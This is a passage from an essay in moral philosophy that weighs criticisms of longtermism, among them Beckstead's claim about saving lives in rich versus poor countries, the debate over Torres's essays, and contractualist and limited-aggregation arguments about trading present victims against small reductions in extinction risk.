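A welfare total for the species also omits whether the people harmed are the ones who later benefit, even if it counts every death at full value. In the *Aeon* essay, Torres writes that, on the longtermist view, a climate disaster that cut the population by 75% for two thousand years would be like a 90-year-old man having stubbed his toe when he was two. But the man went on to enjoy the next 88 years, while the people who died in the disaster would get nothing from humanity's recovery.

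These are good objections to anyone who treats expected welfare as the whole of ethics. They have less force against Beckstead, whose thesis leaves questions of justice open, or against someone who uses expected-value calculations only to decide where to give money. Such a person can consistently say that Detroit owed Williams compensation, though that conclusion doesn't come from her calculations.

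Karpf also objects to where attention goes, saying that talk of existential risk "serves as cover for ignoring" other dangers. Among the present problems with AI, he names software trained on the records of racist policing. A philosopher may have an excellent account of what we owe Williams and still never think about him. We would need evidence about what people actually do to know whether that has happened and whether funding has shifted too.

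### The replies to Torres

In his response to the short book, Belfield conceded that "many of the criticisms of Bostrom strike true". He found the idea of a future full of flourishing computer simulations unusual, and he thought it counterintuitive to equate tiny reductions in risk with thousands of present lives. He also rejected the mass surveillance that Bostrom had explored as a protection against dangerous technology, because he expects the worst risks to come from states and large companies rather than individuals.

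He defended the argument by saying that Ord, Greaves and MacAskill had rebuilt it without these parts. He said it still works if people never leave Earth and never live inside computers. Ord connects it with ethical traditions besides utilitarianism, including conservatism, virtue ethics and obligations to the past. He also proposes a "Long Reflection", in which humanity would decide what to do with its future before settling space or changing its own nature. People could then choose to stay human and on Earth, and longtermists would not have to call that a catastrophe.

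The defence is weakest on tiny probabilities. Belfield says longtermists can do without them, because Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six and good policies might cut it by 1–10%. But Greaves and MacAskill themselves compared a millionth of a percentage point with a million lives, in the version of their paper that appeared later in 2021. Using larger probabilities does not raise the priority of present victims either. Cutting a one-in-six risk by 1% lowers it by 1 in 600, which with 10^14 lives at stake is worth about 170 billion lives in expectation. Belfield's version of longtermism is easier to believe than Bostrom's, but helping Williams still ranks far lower under it. Belfield acknowledges this, saying that one must unfortunately choose among many huge tragedies, and that most longtermists began by working against extreme poverty or factory farming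 and feel very conflicted.

Torres told readers of *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?* that the target was "Bostromism", meaning the moral claims in Bostrom's work. It combined transhumanism with total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare. This makes the charge much narrower. Torres added that Bostromism had hugely influenced leading longtermists, and another reader pointed out that critics may judge a movement by what most of its members believe, even if its official definition omits those beliefs. Both points are reasonable, but people can be influenced by Bostromism without agreeing with it, so Torres would have to show which of Bostrom's premises Ord or MacAskill still needs.

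A researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute wrote a second reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, this time to the two essays, and accused Torres of misreading longtermism and quoting selectively. According to the reply, when Bostrom wrote that priorities one to four should be to reduce existential risk, he was saying what follows for standard utilitarians, and Torres left out that qualification. Torres also quoted Bostrom's description of a collapse of civilisation from which humanity recovers as "a small misstep for mankind", but omitted his next sentence, which says that perhaps we should regard both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad.

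Torres reprinted the first half of this reply with comments between its paragraphs. The comments say that the essays criticise a view and not Bostrom himself, so it does not matter whether he is a utilitarian, and that the words "unimaginably bad" play virtually no role in the rest of his thought. That is a fair answer as an account of what the view implies, but readers of the essays needed the missing sentence to judge whether Bostrom is indifferent to lesser disasters. The two sides agreed on one important point. The reply insisted that Beckstead gives lives in rich and poor countries the same intrinsic value, and Torres answered that the essays had never said otherwise.

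They still disagreed most about possible people. The reply imagines that everyone on Earth discovers they are sterile. It says there would be a further loss beyond the grief of people who wanted children, because nobody would be left to enjoy the world. Torres denies that there would be any further loss, and calls the unborn billions "figments of our imagination". Nobody mourns Jack, a man who might have been born twenty years ago but wasn't, and Torres finds it absurd to equate his absence with the death of a best friend. But even if the friend's death is far worse than Jack's absence, an empty Earth could still be a loss. Torres acknowledges that person-affecting views have problems but does not discuss them there. The reply largely assumes that extinction is bad, and offers little to anyone who does not already feel that an empty world would be a tragedy.

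The reply also argues that longtermists are asking where the next dollar would do the most good, not how society should divide all its resources. In 2021 they were spending roughly $200 million a year, while the world spent about $60 billion on ice cream, and almost all of them would have liked governments to spend much more on climate change. The reply adds that nobody would call a campaigner against genocide heartless for not working on local murders. Torres stopped before reaching this part, promising to address the second half the following week. The argument is a good answer to the charge that longtermists want society to abandon people like Williams, whose compensation was Detroit's responsibility and did not come out of anyone's budget for preventing extinction. It is a weaker answer for a victim whose best hope of getting a lawyer is a donor with $100 to give, because longtermists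 would advise that donor to give the money elsewhere.

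## Beckstead's claim about saving lives in rich and poor countries

Critics who say that longtermists rank living people by their usefulness to the future usually cite a paragraph on page 11 of Beckstead's dissertation. He writes that it now seems "more plausible" to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. His reasoning covers improving lives as well as saving them, so it extends to people AI has harmed. If a lawyer had time to help either Robert Williams in Detroit or one of the Kenyan labellers, and their cases were otherwise alike, Beckstead's reasoning would favour helping Williams.

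### From a blind child to rich countries

The argument begins on page 3, where Beckstead imagines curing a child's blindness. The child will have a better life, which Beckstead calls a proximate benefit because it is fairly quick and predictable. But the child may also earn more as an adult, his parents will have more free time, and his school will spend less on teaching him. Other people gain from this and affect others in turn. Beckstead calls these indirect effects ripple effects, and says it can be argued that over a long enough time they far outweigh the benefit to the child.

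His main evidence is economic growth. Many countries have grown steadily for about 200 years, and he finds it believable that extra resources at the start would have compounded at a similar rate. At 2% a year, an extra dollar of output becomes about $52 after 200 years.

Some good deeds should then matter much more than others that relieve as much suffering. Beckstead suggests on page 4 that hospice care and anaesthetics for animals arguably have much less significant ripple effects than improving people's computers. On page 11 he says he believes that reducing the suffering of animals on factory farms does very little to shape the far future, so he now considers it much less important, compared with other things, than he used to.

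Beckstead writes that saving lives in poor countries may have significantly smaller ripple effects than saving lives in rich countries, because richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more. He says the two are about equally important by "ordinary enlightened humanitarian standards". But because he judges actions by their effects on the far future, he leans towards the view that saving a life in a rich country is more important.

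Here, as elsewhere in the dissertation, Beckstead uses "important" to refer only to good and bad consequences, and he leaves questions of justice open. This protects him less than it might seem to, because he also says his arguments matter to people who believe in duties and rights, since most of them give consequences some weight. Someone with such a view could decide that we owe more to the worse-off, but she would still have to weigh the ripple effects against that obligation.

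Beckstead was tentative. On page 10 he says that nobody knows how extensively, or how positively, ordinary actions affect the far future. He repeats the claim about countries on page 72 with a "may", and remarks that people would not normally give this consideration much weight "in deciding which lives to save". The paragraph on page 11 is also in a section called "Why the question is practically significant". So he had real choices in mind, though he recommended none.

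### How other writers have quoted it

Kessler quotes the passage but omits, without an ellipsis, the sentence about humanitarian standards and the "But" that follows it. His readers therefore cannot tell that Beckstead knew he was departing from a standard on which the lives count about equally. The omission makes Beckstead look more careless than he was, though the quotation still includes his full conclusion, with its qualifier "other things being equal". Kessler introduces the quotation as an example of longtermists calculating the value of a person in poverty as "radically less" than that of someone more fortunate. The passage supports this only if "value" means value to other people.

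Some critical discussions keep the sentence. In a comment under Belfield's post, a reader called jtm, who had put Torres's short book on a course syllabus, quoted the passage with the sentence included and cited the book as the source. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, the second of the two replies to Torres, says that Torres's *Current Affairs* essay used three sentences from the dissertation. It objects that Torres introduced them by saying how enthusiastically Ord had praised the dissertation, when Ord might have been praising any of the other 197 pages.

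Some defenders have been inexact too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, wrote in the same thread that the claim was "a paragraph on one page" of a long thesis, but he overlooked page 72.

### Do productive people leave bigger ripples?

Beckstead's distinction between speeding up development and changing its trajectory poses a problem for his argument. Speeding up development means that the world reaches much the same future sooner, while changing its trajectory means that it reaches a different one. He says that if Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so Edison's main achievement was to bring it forward. Innovation and productive work, Beckstead's two reasons for favouring rich countries, mainly speed up development in this way. But like Bostrom, he argues that speeding up development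 matters much less in itself than preventing extinction.

Compound growth cannot close that gap. An economy growing at 2% a year would be 10^86 times larger after ten thousand years, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Growth has to level off long before then. After that, a world that had developed a year faster would be only a year ahead.

The people who change the trajectory may not live in productive places. Beckstead's examples of trajectory changes include the death of Jesus and the letters of Paul, and he says nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life. Someone looking for the most productive part of the Roman Empire would not have chosen Galilee. Ó hÉigeartaigh offers a similar case from the twelfth century, when a person in what is now Turkey, the home of the great engineer al-Jazari, might have seemed a better bet for the future than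 a person in war-ravaged Britain. He adds that the Mongols could, and mostly did, wipe out such ripple effects within a century.

The rule can fail within a single lifetime. In 1960 South Korea was one of the world's poorest countries, so a donor who followed the rule would have ranked South Korean children near the bottom. Those children grew up to work in one of the world's most inventive economies.

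Faster development could still matter a great deal if it changed the risk of extinction. In a calculation he calls speculative, Beckstead supposes that over the next hundred years there is a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear one, and a 1% chance that this kills everybody. He also supposes that the risk of war would be 1% lower if humanity got through the period in 99 years instead of 100. The risk of extinction would then fall by 10^-8. Since he expects civilisation to last ten billion years, each year of faster development would be worth 100 expected years of civilisation.

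His figures also allow a rough estimate for a single life. Suppose that the world's 8 billion people contribute equally to progress and each work for 40 years. One worker then speeds up development by 40 divided by 8 billion, or 5 × 10^-9 of a year. At 100 years of civilisation for each year gained, that adds 5 × 10^-7 years. For 8 billion people, this comes to 4,000 years of life, or nearly 60 lives of 70 years. The ripple effects would indeed far outweigh the one life saved, and those of a worker ten times as productive as the average would be worth nearly 600 lives.

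But Beckstead says he is open to someone else calculating that faster development would instead shorten civilisation's expected future by 100 years. Saving an average worker would then lead to the loss of nearly 60 lives, and saving the very productive one to the loss of nearly 600. A rescuer who believed this would save the less productive of two people, and would do better still to save neither. This possibility should worry anyone who fears advanced AI, because companies in rich countries are building most of it. Beckstead thinks the good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel out. He may be right, but a rescuer who knows that an effect is large has no reason to choose one person over another until she also knows whether it is good.

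Inequality is another reason to doubt the ranking. Ó hÉigeartaigh says people have often argued that inequality makes societies unstable. If it does, he says, anything that increases it might do lasting damage, whichever countries are rich at the time. He admits that this is hard to prove, but it is no more speculative than the claim about innovation, and another part of the dissertation lends it some support. Beckstead thinks that teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might improve the whole future by a small fraction. If people in rich countries learned to regard deaths in poor ones as less important, the harm to their values might last just as long.

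Evidence is also unlikely to show who is right. In the discussion of *Is the Far Future Irrelevant for Moral Decision-Making?*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called titotal rejected the comparison between helping the far future and helping a distant country, because people can visit a distant country, see what is happening there and make reasonably informed decisions about how to help. A charity can count malaria deaths before and after it hands out nets, but nobody can check whether saving a life in Ohio did more for the far future than saving one in Malawi.

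### What happens when costs differ

Beckstead compares saving one life with saving another, but a donor also has to consider how much each costs. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, another post on the forum, puts the cost of saving a life through programmes such as malaria nets at $4,500, close to the $4,000 that Greaves and MacAskill use.

US federal agencies commonly value a "statistical life" at upwards of $10 million when deciding which safety rules are worth their cost, though there is no single price for saving a life in the United States. They base the figure on what people will give up for a little more safety. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

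At those prices, $10 million would save one American or about 2,200 people in countries with malaria. To prefer saving the American, a donor would have to believe that it did more than 2,200 times as much good as saving one of the others, ripple effects included. Output per person in the United States is very roughly a hundred times that of the poorest countries at market exchange rates. If ripple effects rose in line with output, the nets would still do about 22 times as much good. Innovation is more concentrated than output, so a donor could argue that its ripple effects make up the difference, but she would need a very large estimate of those effects and some reason to trust it.

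The $10 million is roughly the most that regulators think is worth paying to save a life, and cheaper opportunities may exist. If a programme saved American lives for $100,000 each, the ratio needed would fall to about 22. Anyone who thought ripple effects were proportional to output would then choose the American programme, so the argument could still do harm in some cases even though average costs are high.

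The comparison also depends on the age of the people saved. Malaria kills mostly young children, who have their whole working lives ahead of them, whereas most people who die in rich countries are old. Comparing a life saved in each place will therefore often mean comparing a child with a pensioner, and even by Beckstead's standard the child may have the larger effect on the future.

A strong longtermist is unlikely to fund either programme. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that AI safety work is a better use of money than even malaria nets, so an American hospital would also have to be a better use of money than AI safety work to get funded. Belfield makes a related point in reply to the charge that longtermists want to give to the rich instead of the extremely poor. He says they might pay scientists or charities in rich countries, but they ultimately hope to benefit future generations.

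In some choices, though, the costs are about equal. Suppose a manufacturer has a spare batch of vaccine that would save 1,000 people of the same age in either Germany or Malawi, and shipping it to either country costs the same. Beckstead's reasoning favours Germany. Charities can save lives cheaply in Malawi, but that does not affect this choice because the vaccine already exists. Defenders would have to say either that the ripple effects are too uncertain to count or that it would be unfair to count them.

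### Ranking people by their usefulness

Philosophers debated this kind of choice long before longtermism. Hyde (2023), in *The Problem with Longtermism*, recalls a case from William Godwin's *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793) in which a fire has trapped Archbishop Fénelon and his chambermaid, and a rescuer can save only one. Godwin said the rescuer should save the archbishop, even if the chambermaid was the rescuer's wife or mother, because Fénelon was about to write a book that Godwin thought would improve thousands of readers. Hyde finds the idea very objectionable and quotes Pope John Paul II, who warned that utilitarians end up using persons in the same way as things.

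Godwin also held that the archbishop was worth more than the chambermaid. Longtermists usually reject such rankings of people's worth, as Wilkinson does in *How to neglect the long term*. But Godwin's example concerned one man and one book, while Beckstead's argument relies on national averages. A rescuer who followed it and knew nothing else about two strangers would have to choose between them by nationality.

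The same reasoning also applies to people within a country. Beckstead writes on page 71 that some people are not productive members of society and that helping them may have limited ripple effects. He adds that it is often hard to predict who they will be, so helping people in general still tends to make society more productive. But hospital staff can usually tell when a patient has retired or will never be able to work.

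Critics may be unmoved when defenders insist that Beckstead values all lives equally in themselves. In an analogous case, a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it, a software engineer and a cleaner. The doctors tell both patients that every life has equal worth, then give the ventilator to the engineer because he is more likely to invent something. The cleaner may accept that the doctors were sincere and still feel insulted, because whether she lived depended on what other people could get out of her.

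The philosopher Frances Kamm considered a rescuer who can either save one person or save another and also cure a third person's sore throat. She argued that the sore throat should not decide whom to save, because the first person would lose an equal chance of living for the sake of something trivial. Her example doesn't refute Beckstead, who thinks the ripple effects are far from trivial. Dan Brock asked more generally whether health services should count indirect benefits, including economic ones such as an employer's gain when a patient returns to work. A health service that refused to count them would have no reason to apply Beckstead's ranking.

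Few people would refuse in every case to give someone priority because they are useful to others. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many governments vaccinated health workers early, partly so they could keep treating everyone else. These workers were useful because of their job in that emergency, and the patients who had to wait for a vaccine stood to benefit from their work. But a Malawian who goes without life-saving help so that Germany can innovate faster may never benefit, and she can do little about her country's average productivity.

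Andreas Mogensen, in *Meaning, Medicine and Merit* (2020), argues that the egalitarian objection to favouring useful patients is best understood as an objection to what the practice expresses. Passing someone over because she is less useful conveys something about her standing, whatever the doctors privately believe. This accounts well for the cleaner's anger and helps explain why critics react so strongly to a ranking by country. European governments once ruled many of today's poor countries and openly treated the people there as inferior, so a policy of saving people in rich countries first would remind people of that history even if its only aim were innovation.

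Mogensen also thinks objections of this kind are generally flimsy, because what a practice expresses depends on its setting. If so, critics have a stronger case against a health ministry that publishes such a ranking than against a donor who uses it privately. Many critics would still think the donor wrong to rank people this way, even if nobody ever found out, but to defend that view they need an argument about fairness as well as one about insult.

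### The debate on the Effective Altruism Forum

Some of the criticism came from longtermists. In the March 2021 thread under Belfield's post, jtm, a longtermist, called the passage "very objectionable" as written. He thought an argument with such a troubling conclusion needed strong evidence, and that Beckstead should at least have admitted how speculative his premises were and warned that people might use them to neglect global poverty. He also distrusted any argument that concludes we should prioritize people like ourselves. Dylan Balfour checked the surrounding pages and decided they did not significantly change how to read the passage. Both men admired the dissertation as a whole.

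Another commenter, Garrison, objected that the passage did not reflect what saving lives actually costs. Julia Wise, who had corresponded with Beckstead around the time he was writing, replied to this sort of complaint. She said he knew very well how much cheaper it is to save lives in poor countries. He was giving 10% of his graduate stipend to global poverty charities.

*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* adds that Beckstead joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, in 2010, when it dealt only with global poverty. He founded its first group in the United States, served on its board, and donated thousands of dollars while earning about $20,000 a year. This is good evidence that he did not undervalue the lives of poor people, but it doesn't show that his argument was sound, and most readers of the passage won't know about his donations.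 His reasoning also mattered more once he ran the FTX Future Fund, which gave large grants to longtermist causes.

Other defenders appealed to the passage's genre. Holly Elmore wrote that if anyone should be allowed to think hypothetically, it is a philosophy student writing a dissertation. Ó hÉigeartaigh described the arguments as "abstracted from time and space". That description is hard to reconcile with the title of the section containing the passage, or with the passage's premises about how productive workers are now. The *Response* says that the passage has no clear practical consequences, which is hard to reconcile with the same title and premises.

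Ó hÉigeartaigh doubted that the claim was true, and he conceded that one could reasonably call the paragraph "thoughtless", coming from a white Western author in this century. But he was angry that Torres had used it to accuse a whole field of white supremacy. By his account, Torres meant the term as critical race theorists use it, for white people benefiting from and maintaining a system that preserves colonial privilege. Most readers take it to mean the belief that white people are superior and should dominate others, and nothing in the passage suggests that Beckstead believed this. Balfour thought that the academic sense might fit the passage, though he stressed that this did not make Beckstead a white supremacist.

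In the academic sense, effects matter more than motives, so critics need to show that people have acted on the argument. Ó hÉigeartaigh said he had found nothing in the effective altruist or longtermist literature that built on it. He had an interest in defending the field, but anyone who knew of a counterexample could have produced one. Three years later, Kessler also used Beckstead's paragraph to illustrate the ranking of lives.

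## Whether small benefits to many can outweigh a grave harm to one

Someone could accept all of Beckstead's guesses about ripple effects and still object to what philosophers call aggregation, which is deciding what to do by adding up benefits and harms across different people. Longtermists rely on aggregation whenever they put present victims last. But harms and benefits happen to particular people, and it isn't obvious that many small benefits to others can justify leaving one person to suffer something terrible.

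### Complaints that belong to one person

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) imagines a bystander who sees a man lying unconscious on a railway track. She can pull a lever to stop the driverless train, but this will make everyone on board somewhat late. Most people think she must pull the lever, however many passengers there are. But if delays are harms and harms add up, then with enough passengers she would prevent more harm by letting the train kill the man.

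The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism explains why she must stop the train. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, summarises it as the view that an action is right only if a principle that no individual could reasonably reject allows it. People may reject a principle only for personal reasons, such as the burden it would place on them, and may not appeal to the total amount of good. A person's complaint is their objection to a policy because of the burden it places on them. The bystander compares the man's complaint with each passenger's separately. His is always stronger, and the passengers cannot combine their delays into a stronger complaint.

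A strict ban on adding up different people's complaints also has unattractive results. A doctor who could save either one person from death or ten people from quadriplegia would have to save the one, even if the ten were ten thousand. Many philosophers therefore prefer limited aggregation, which lets weaker complaints add up only if each is strong enough to be relevant to the strongest. On this view, ten cases of quadriplegia can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

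Curran builds on work by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve to define when a smaller harm is relevant to a larger one. People may give their own interests some extra weight, so nobody has to become quadriplegic to save a stranger's life, but anyone should put up with a headache to do it. Under Curran's sacrifice test, a smaller harm is relevant only if a person may refuse to spare a stranger the larger harm by suffering the smaller one.

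Opponents of aggregation give two main reasons for limiting it. One is that nobody suffers the total, since no passenger lives through a million delays. This reason alone would also rule out adding up deaths, because nobody dies ten times, yet most people would save ten lives rather than one. The other reason, which Kamm developed, is that weighing trivial harms against someone's life fails to take seriously what that person stands to lose. This better explains why headaches and quadriplegia count differently against a life.

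Most of these philosophers limit aggregation when judging what we ought to do, but not when judging which outcomes are best, so they can accept strong longtermism as a claim about value and reject it as a claim about duty. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, points out that this makes the objection more serious than longtermists have recognised. Knowing which option is best does not help a donor decide what to do if choosing that option is wrong.

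### A year in jail against three minutes of life

Suppose an innocent man will almost certainly spend a year in jail because of a false face-recognition match. A donor can pay for a lawyer who will free him, or give the same money to a project that cuts everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10 million. Across 8 billion people, the project prevents 800 deaths in expectation. If each person has 50 years left, a utilitarian would fund the project, because it saves 40,000 years of life in expectation while the lawyer spares one man a year in jail.

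But the project adds only five millionths of a year, or under three minutes, to the expected life of any one person with 50 years left. Even if a year in jail is only a tenth as bad as losing a year of life, the prisoner stands to lose 20,000 times as much as anyone else. A strict contractualist who compares people's prospects one pair at a time would therefore pay for the lawyer rather than the project.

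A donor who accepts limited aggregation does the same if she applies Curran's test. Greaves and MacAskill put the risk of dying in a 500-mile drive at about one in a million, so a risk of 1 in 10 million is about that of driving 50 miles. That risk would hardly justify refusing to make the drive to free an innocent man from a year in jail. Each of the 8 billion complaints is therefore too weak to be relevant, and the donor may not add them up.

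Including future people doesn't help the project's case either. If the project protected 10^16 of them to the same degree, it would save a billion lives in expectation instead of 800, but each person's complaint would be as weak as before. In Bostrom's calculations, a large enough population can make up for almost any shortfall in probability, which a contractualist doesn't allow. Curran assumes throughout that future people have claims just as people alive today do, so her argument doesn't need a person-affecting view.

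### Judging before or after the outcome is known

The comparison so far is ex ante, meaning it uses each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. A complaint against a risk is then the complaint against the harm, discounted by how unlikely the harm is. A contractualist can also judge ex post, by considering the complaints people would have in the outcomes a policy would lead to, even if nobody can yet name those people.

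The verdict changes if the risks of death are independent, as they roughly are with car crashes. The project will then save about 800 people, almost certainly between 700 and 900. Each of them would otherwise lose 50 years of life, which is much worse than a year in jail. Even a contractualist who refuses to add up harms and benefits across people must therefore fund the project if she judges ex post.

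Johann Frick defends ex ante judgement in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), and Rüger sets out his main example. A virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die.
- Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children in full health but is certain to fail 1,000 others, whom doctors have already identified from their genes.

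Someone who judges ex post must prefer Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 2, because Vaccine 2 is practically certain to leave at least one child dead. Frick argues for Vaccine 2. Suppose that full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Each child's expected value is then 9.99 with Vaccine 2 and only 8 with Vaccine 1, so anyone choosing for the sake of a single child would pick Vaccine 2. Doctors who chose it could tell every child that they had done what was best for her. They could not say this to the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 was certain to fail. Scanlon had previously judged ex post, and Frick's argument helped change his mind.

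But Frick's reasoning can also favor the project over the prisoner. Suppose the donor had to choose before the arrest, when each of 8 billion people was equally likely to be the victim. Each person's expected time in jail would then be about four thousandths of a second, compared with nearly three minutes of life gained from the project. Everyone, including the man police later arrested, would have wanted her to fund the project.

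One reply is that nobody offered the prisoner this bargain, and what he would have agreed to beforehand does not help him now that he is in a cell. A weaker reply is that the chances are unequal, since all three of the known wrongful arrests of this kind in Detroit were of Black people. That makes the policy less fair, but a risk a thousand times higher would still come to only four seconds.

### When everyone dies together

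Longtermists worry mostly about catastrophes that would kill everyone at once, unlike the risks of driving. Curran first argued that this difference matters a great deal in a working paper, *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (2022). In the published version, a philanthropist can pay to treat ten dying patients or fund research on AI security. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe in a country of 100 million people, saving 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment.

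But the research will save either all 100 million people or, far more probably, nobody; 50 is only the expected number. Arthur can't tell the ten patients that he is letting them die so that 50 others can live, because he is almost certain that nobody else would die if he treated them. Curran says that even judging ex post, Arthur must discount each of the 100 million complaints by 99.99995%. They are then too weak to compete with the patients' complaints, whether Arthur accepts limited aggregation or none.

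If the project in the detention case works like Arthur's research, it has a 1 in 10 million chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. The expected number of deaths prevented is still 800. But a donor who pays the lawyer can now be almost sure that nobody will die because of her choice, so she should free the prisoner even if she judges ex post.

One objection is that Curran discounts too early. One person's death is relevant to another's, so Arthur could first decide that the 100 million complaints may be added and only then discount them, which would leave 50 deaths against ten. Curran replies with the example of a new flight path that would save many passengers time but cross an island whose only inhabitant would face a tiny risk of being killed by a falling plane. If his death counted in full when deciding what is relevant, no amount of convenience could justify the route,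 however small the risk. That is a good reason to discount first, but Curran acknowledges that her approach would probably rule out much of the preparation that countries now make for natural disasters. She suggests that there may be no moral theory that lets us both save the man on the track and prepare for catastrophes.

A second objection is that some longtermists think the risk of catastrophe is large. Curran replies that her argument depends on how much of the risk a donor can remove. Even if the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in ten, a donation that lowers it by 1 in 10 million gives each person less than three minutes of expected life. She allows two exceptions. Some acts, such as leaving money in trust, can benefit future people with high probability. And if future people are likely to be very badly off, we should perhaps give their complaints extra weight.

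The answer changes if the project cuts everyone's risk of death by 1 in 100, because someone with 50 years left gains half a year of expected life. Nobody has to accept a 1% risk of death to spare a stranger a year in jail, so these complaints pass the sacrifice test, and 8 billion of them easily outweigh the prisoner's. A strict contractualist still compares the prisoner with one other person at a time, so her verdict depends on how bad a year in jail is.

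| Who is choosing | Separate risks, cut by 1 in 10 million | Shared risk, cut by 1 in 10 million | Shared risk, cut by 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Project | Project | Project |
| Strict contractualist, ex ante | Lawyer | Lawyer | Close |
| Limited aggregation, ex ante | Lawyer | Lawyer | Project |
| Strict contractualist, ex post | Project | Lawyer | Close |
| Limited aggregation, ex post | Project | Lawyer | Project, by the sacrifice test |

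The last entry in the table is a problem for Curran. She also says that people who judge ex post may favour a long-term project only if they can reasonably expect it to save somebody. A project with a 1% chance of saving everyone will probably save nobody, so it fails this condition even though it passes the sacrifice test. The sacrifice test seems the better guide here, because few people would think a donor disrespected the prisoner by preferring a 1% chance of saving everyone on Earth.

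Real spending on AI safety probably falls between the two cases. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, which would give someone with 50 years left a little over four more hours of life on average. A 5,000-mile drive carries the same risk, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a stranger would be obliged to take that risk to keep the man out of jail.

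Limits on aggregation also lead to conflicting judgments when people face the same choice many times. If 100,000 donors must each choose between paying for a lawyer to free a different prisoner and cutting everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10 million, a believer in limited aggregation would approve of each donation for a lawyer. But she would reject the donations as a single policy, because together they would free 100,000 people and give up a cut in risk of about 1 in 100, or 80 million expected deaths prevented. She could judge only whole policies, but then each donor would have to know which other people's choices to count with her own.

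### Benefits that are small but certain

Heikkinen argues that the conflict between longtermism and limited aggregation does not depend only on risk. In Heikkinen's example, Lisa has $1 million to spend on medical care. She can save one person's life now or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million people for minor ailments over hundreds of years. Heikkinen says that a longtermist would choose the foundation, but anyone who limits aggregation would save the life.

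Heikkinen suggests that the survival of humanity may resemble Lisa's foundation, since it would reliably bring moderate benefits to a vast number of people. Heikkinen thinks that being brought into existence, if it is a benefit, is plausibly a smaller one than escaping extreme poverty. Someone who limits aggregation might therefore put ending poverty ahead of preventing extinction. But this argument leaves out the people who would be killed in the extinction, whose complaint is at least as strong as anyone's complaint against poverty.

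In a second case, Sarah can give $1 million to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to extremely poor families, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does basic research on AI. The first gift would certainly help about a thousand households, while the second has a tiny chance of greatly benefiting an enormous number of future people. Heikkinen thinks the most plausible views that limit aggregation imply that she should give to GiveDirectly.

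Heikkinen qualifies the argument in a footnote. Frick does not think we should save one known person no matter how many unknown people we let die, so he treats the strongest complaint as only part of what makes an act right. Heikkinen therefore assumes that the research is not overwhelmingly better in expectation, but longtermists claim that it is. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, AI safety work is tens of trillions of times better than malaria nets. A contractualist who gives totals some weight would have to explain why that weight is not enough here.

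### Whether high stakes override other duties

Greaves and MacAskill argue that totals this large should decide the matter even for people who reject utilitarianism. When the stakes are very high, they say, people ought to choose something close to the best option if doing so breaks no serious moral constraint and requires only a comparatively minor personal sacrifice. They think the most important decisions today meet these conditions. In support, they say that it is right to lie to save a friend's life, and that people in wartime may have to give up luxuries, time with their families and even some of their safety.

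Heikkinen replies that such examples are persuasive because somebody on the other side has at least as much to lose. The friend's claim to live is far stronger than anyone's claim to hear the truth. Suppose instead that we could prevent every broken fingernail in the history of the universe by leaving one person to die. Most people would still save the person, however large the total harm from broken fingernails. If they are right, we have to know how the stakes are divided among people as well as how large they are.

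Greaves and MacAskill answer that small benefits to individuals must sometimes create duties. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a citizen deciding whether to vote, could expect to do very little for any particular person, yet in some such cases they were obliged to act. Heikkinen points out that voters do not normally have to leave anybody to die, and that a voter should miss the election if someone were drowning beside the polling station. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people, and that this may make them relevantly different from a choice between the near and far future. This is a serious concession because their critics are asking about exactly that choice.

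The condition about serious constraints also protects some present victims. Greaves and MacAskill deny that their argument could justify atrocities such as the executions of the French Revolution, even if the long-run results were good. A city that had jailed an innocent man could not use their argument to justify keeping him in jail and spending the savings on AI safety. They address a donor who did not jail him and could spend her money on anything.

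Mogensen (2019), in *What does the future ask of us?*, shows that such stakes might require a donor to give up even her own life. One popular way to make morality less demanding is to let each person count her own interests several times over. Using Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, Mogensen considers a woman who could sacrifice her life to cut the risk of extinction by slightly more than a millionth of a percentage point. To avoid a duty to do so, she would have to value her life at more than 100 million times a stranger's, which is far more than most people would find decent.

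Maximising welfare across generations can require extreme sacrifices even when the case for them doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or on helping poor people. Mogensen describes a simple economic model in which everyone within a generation is equally well off, savings earn 4% and the chance of extinction in each period is 0.1%. To maximise welfare across all generations, people would have to save about 97% of what they produced. *Moral demands and the far future* adds that utilitarians seem committed to the view that duties to people who are badly off now are "decisively trumped" by duties to improve the long-term future. Mogensen is describing what utilitarianism implies, and he suggests in a talk that it would be more sensible to limit the sacrifices morality can require.

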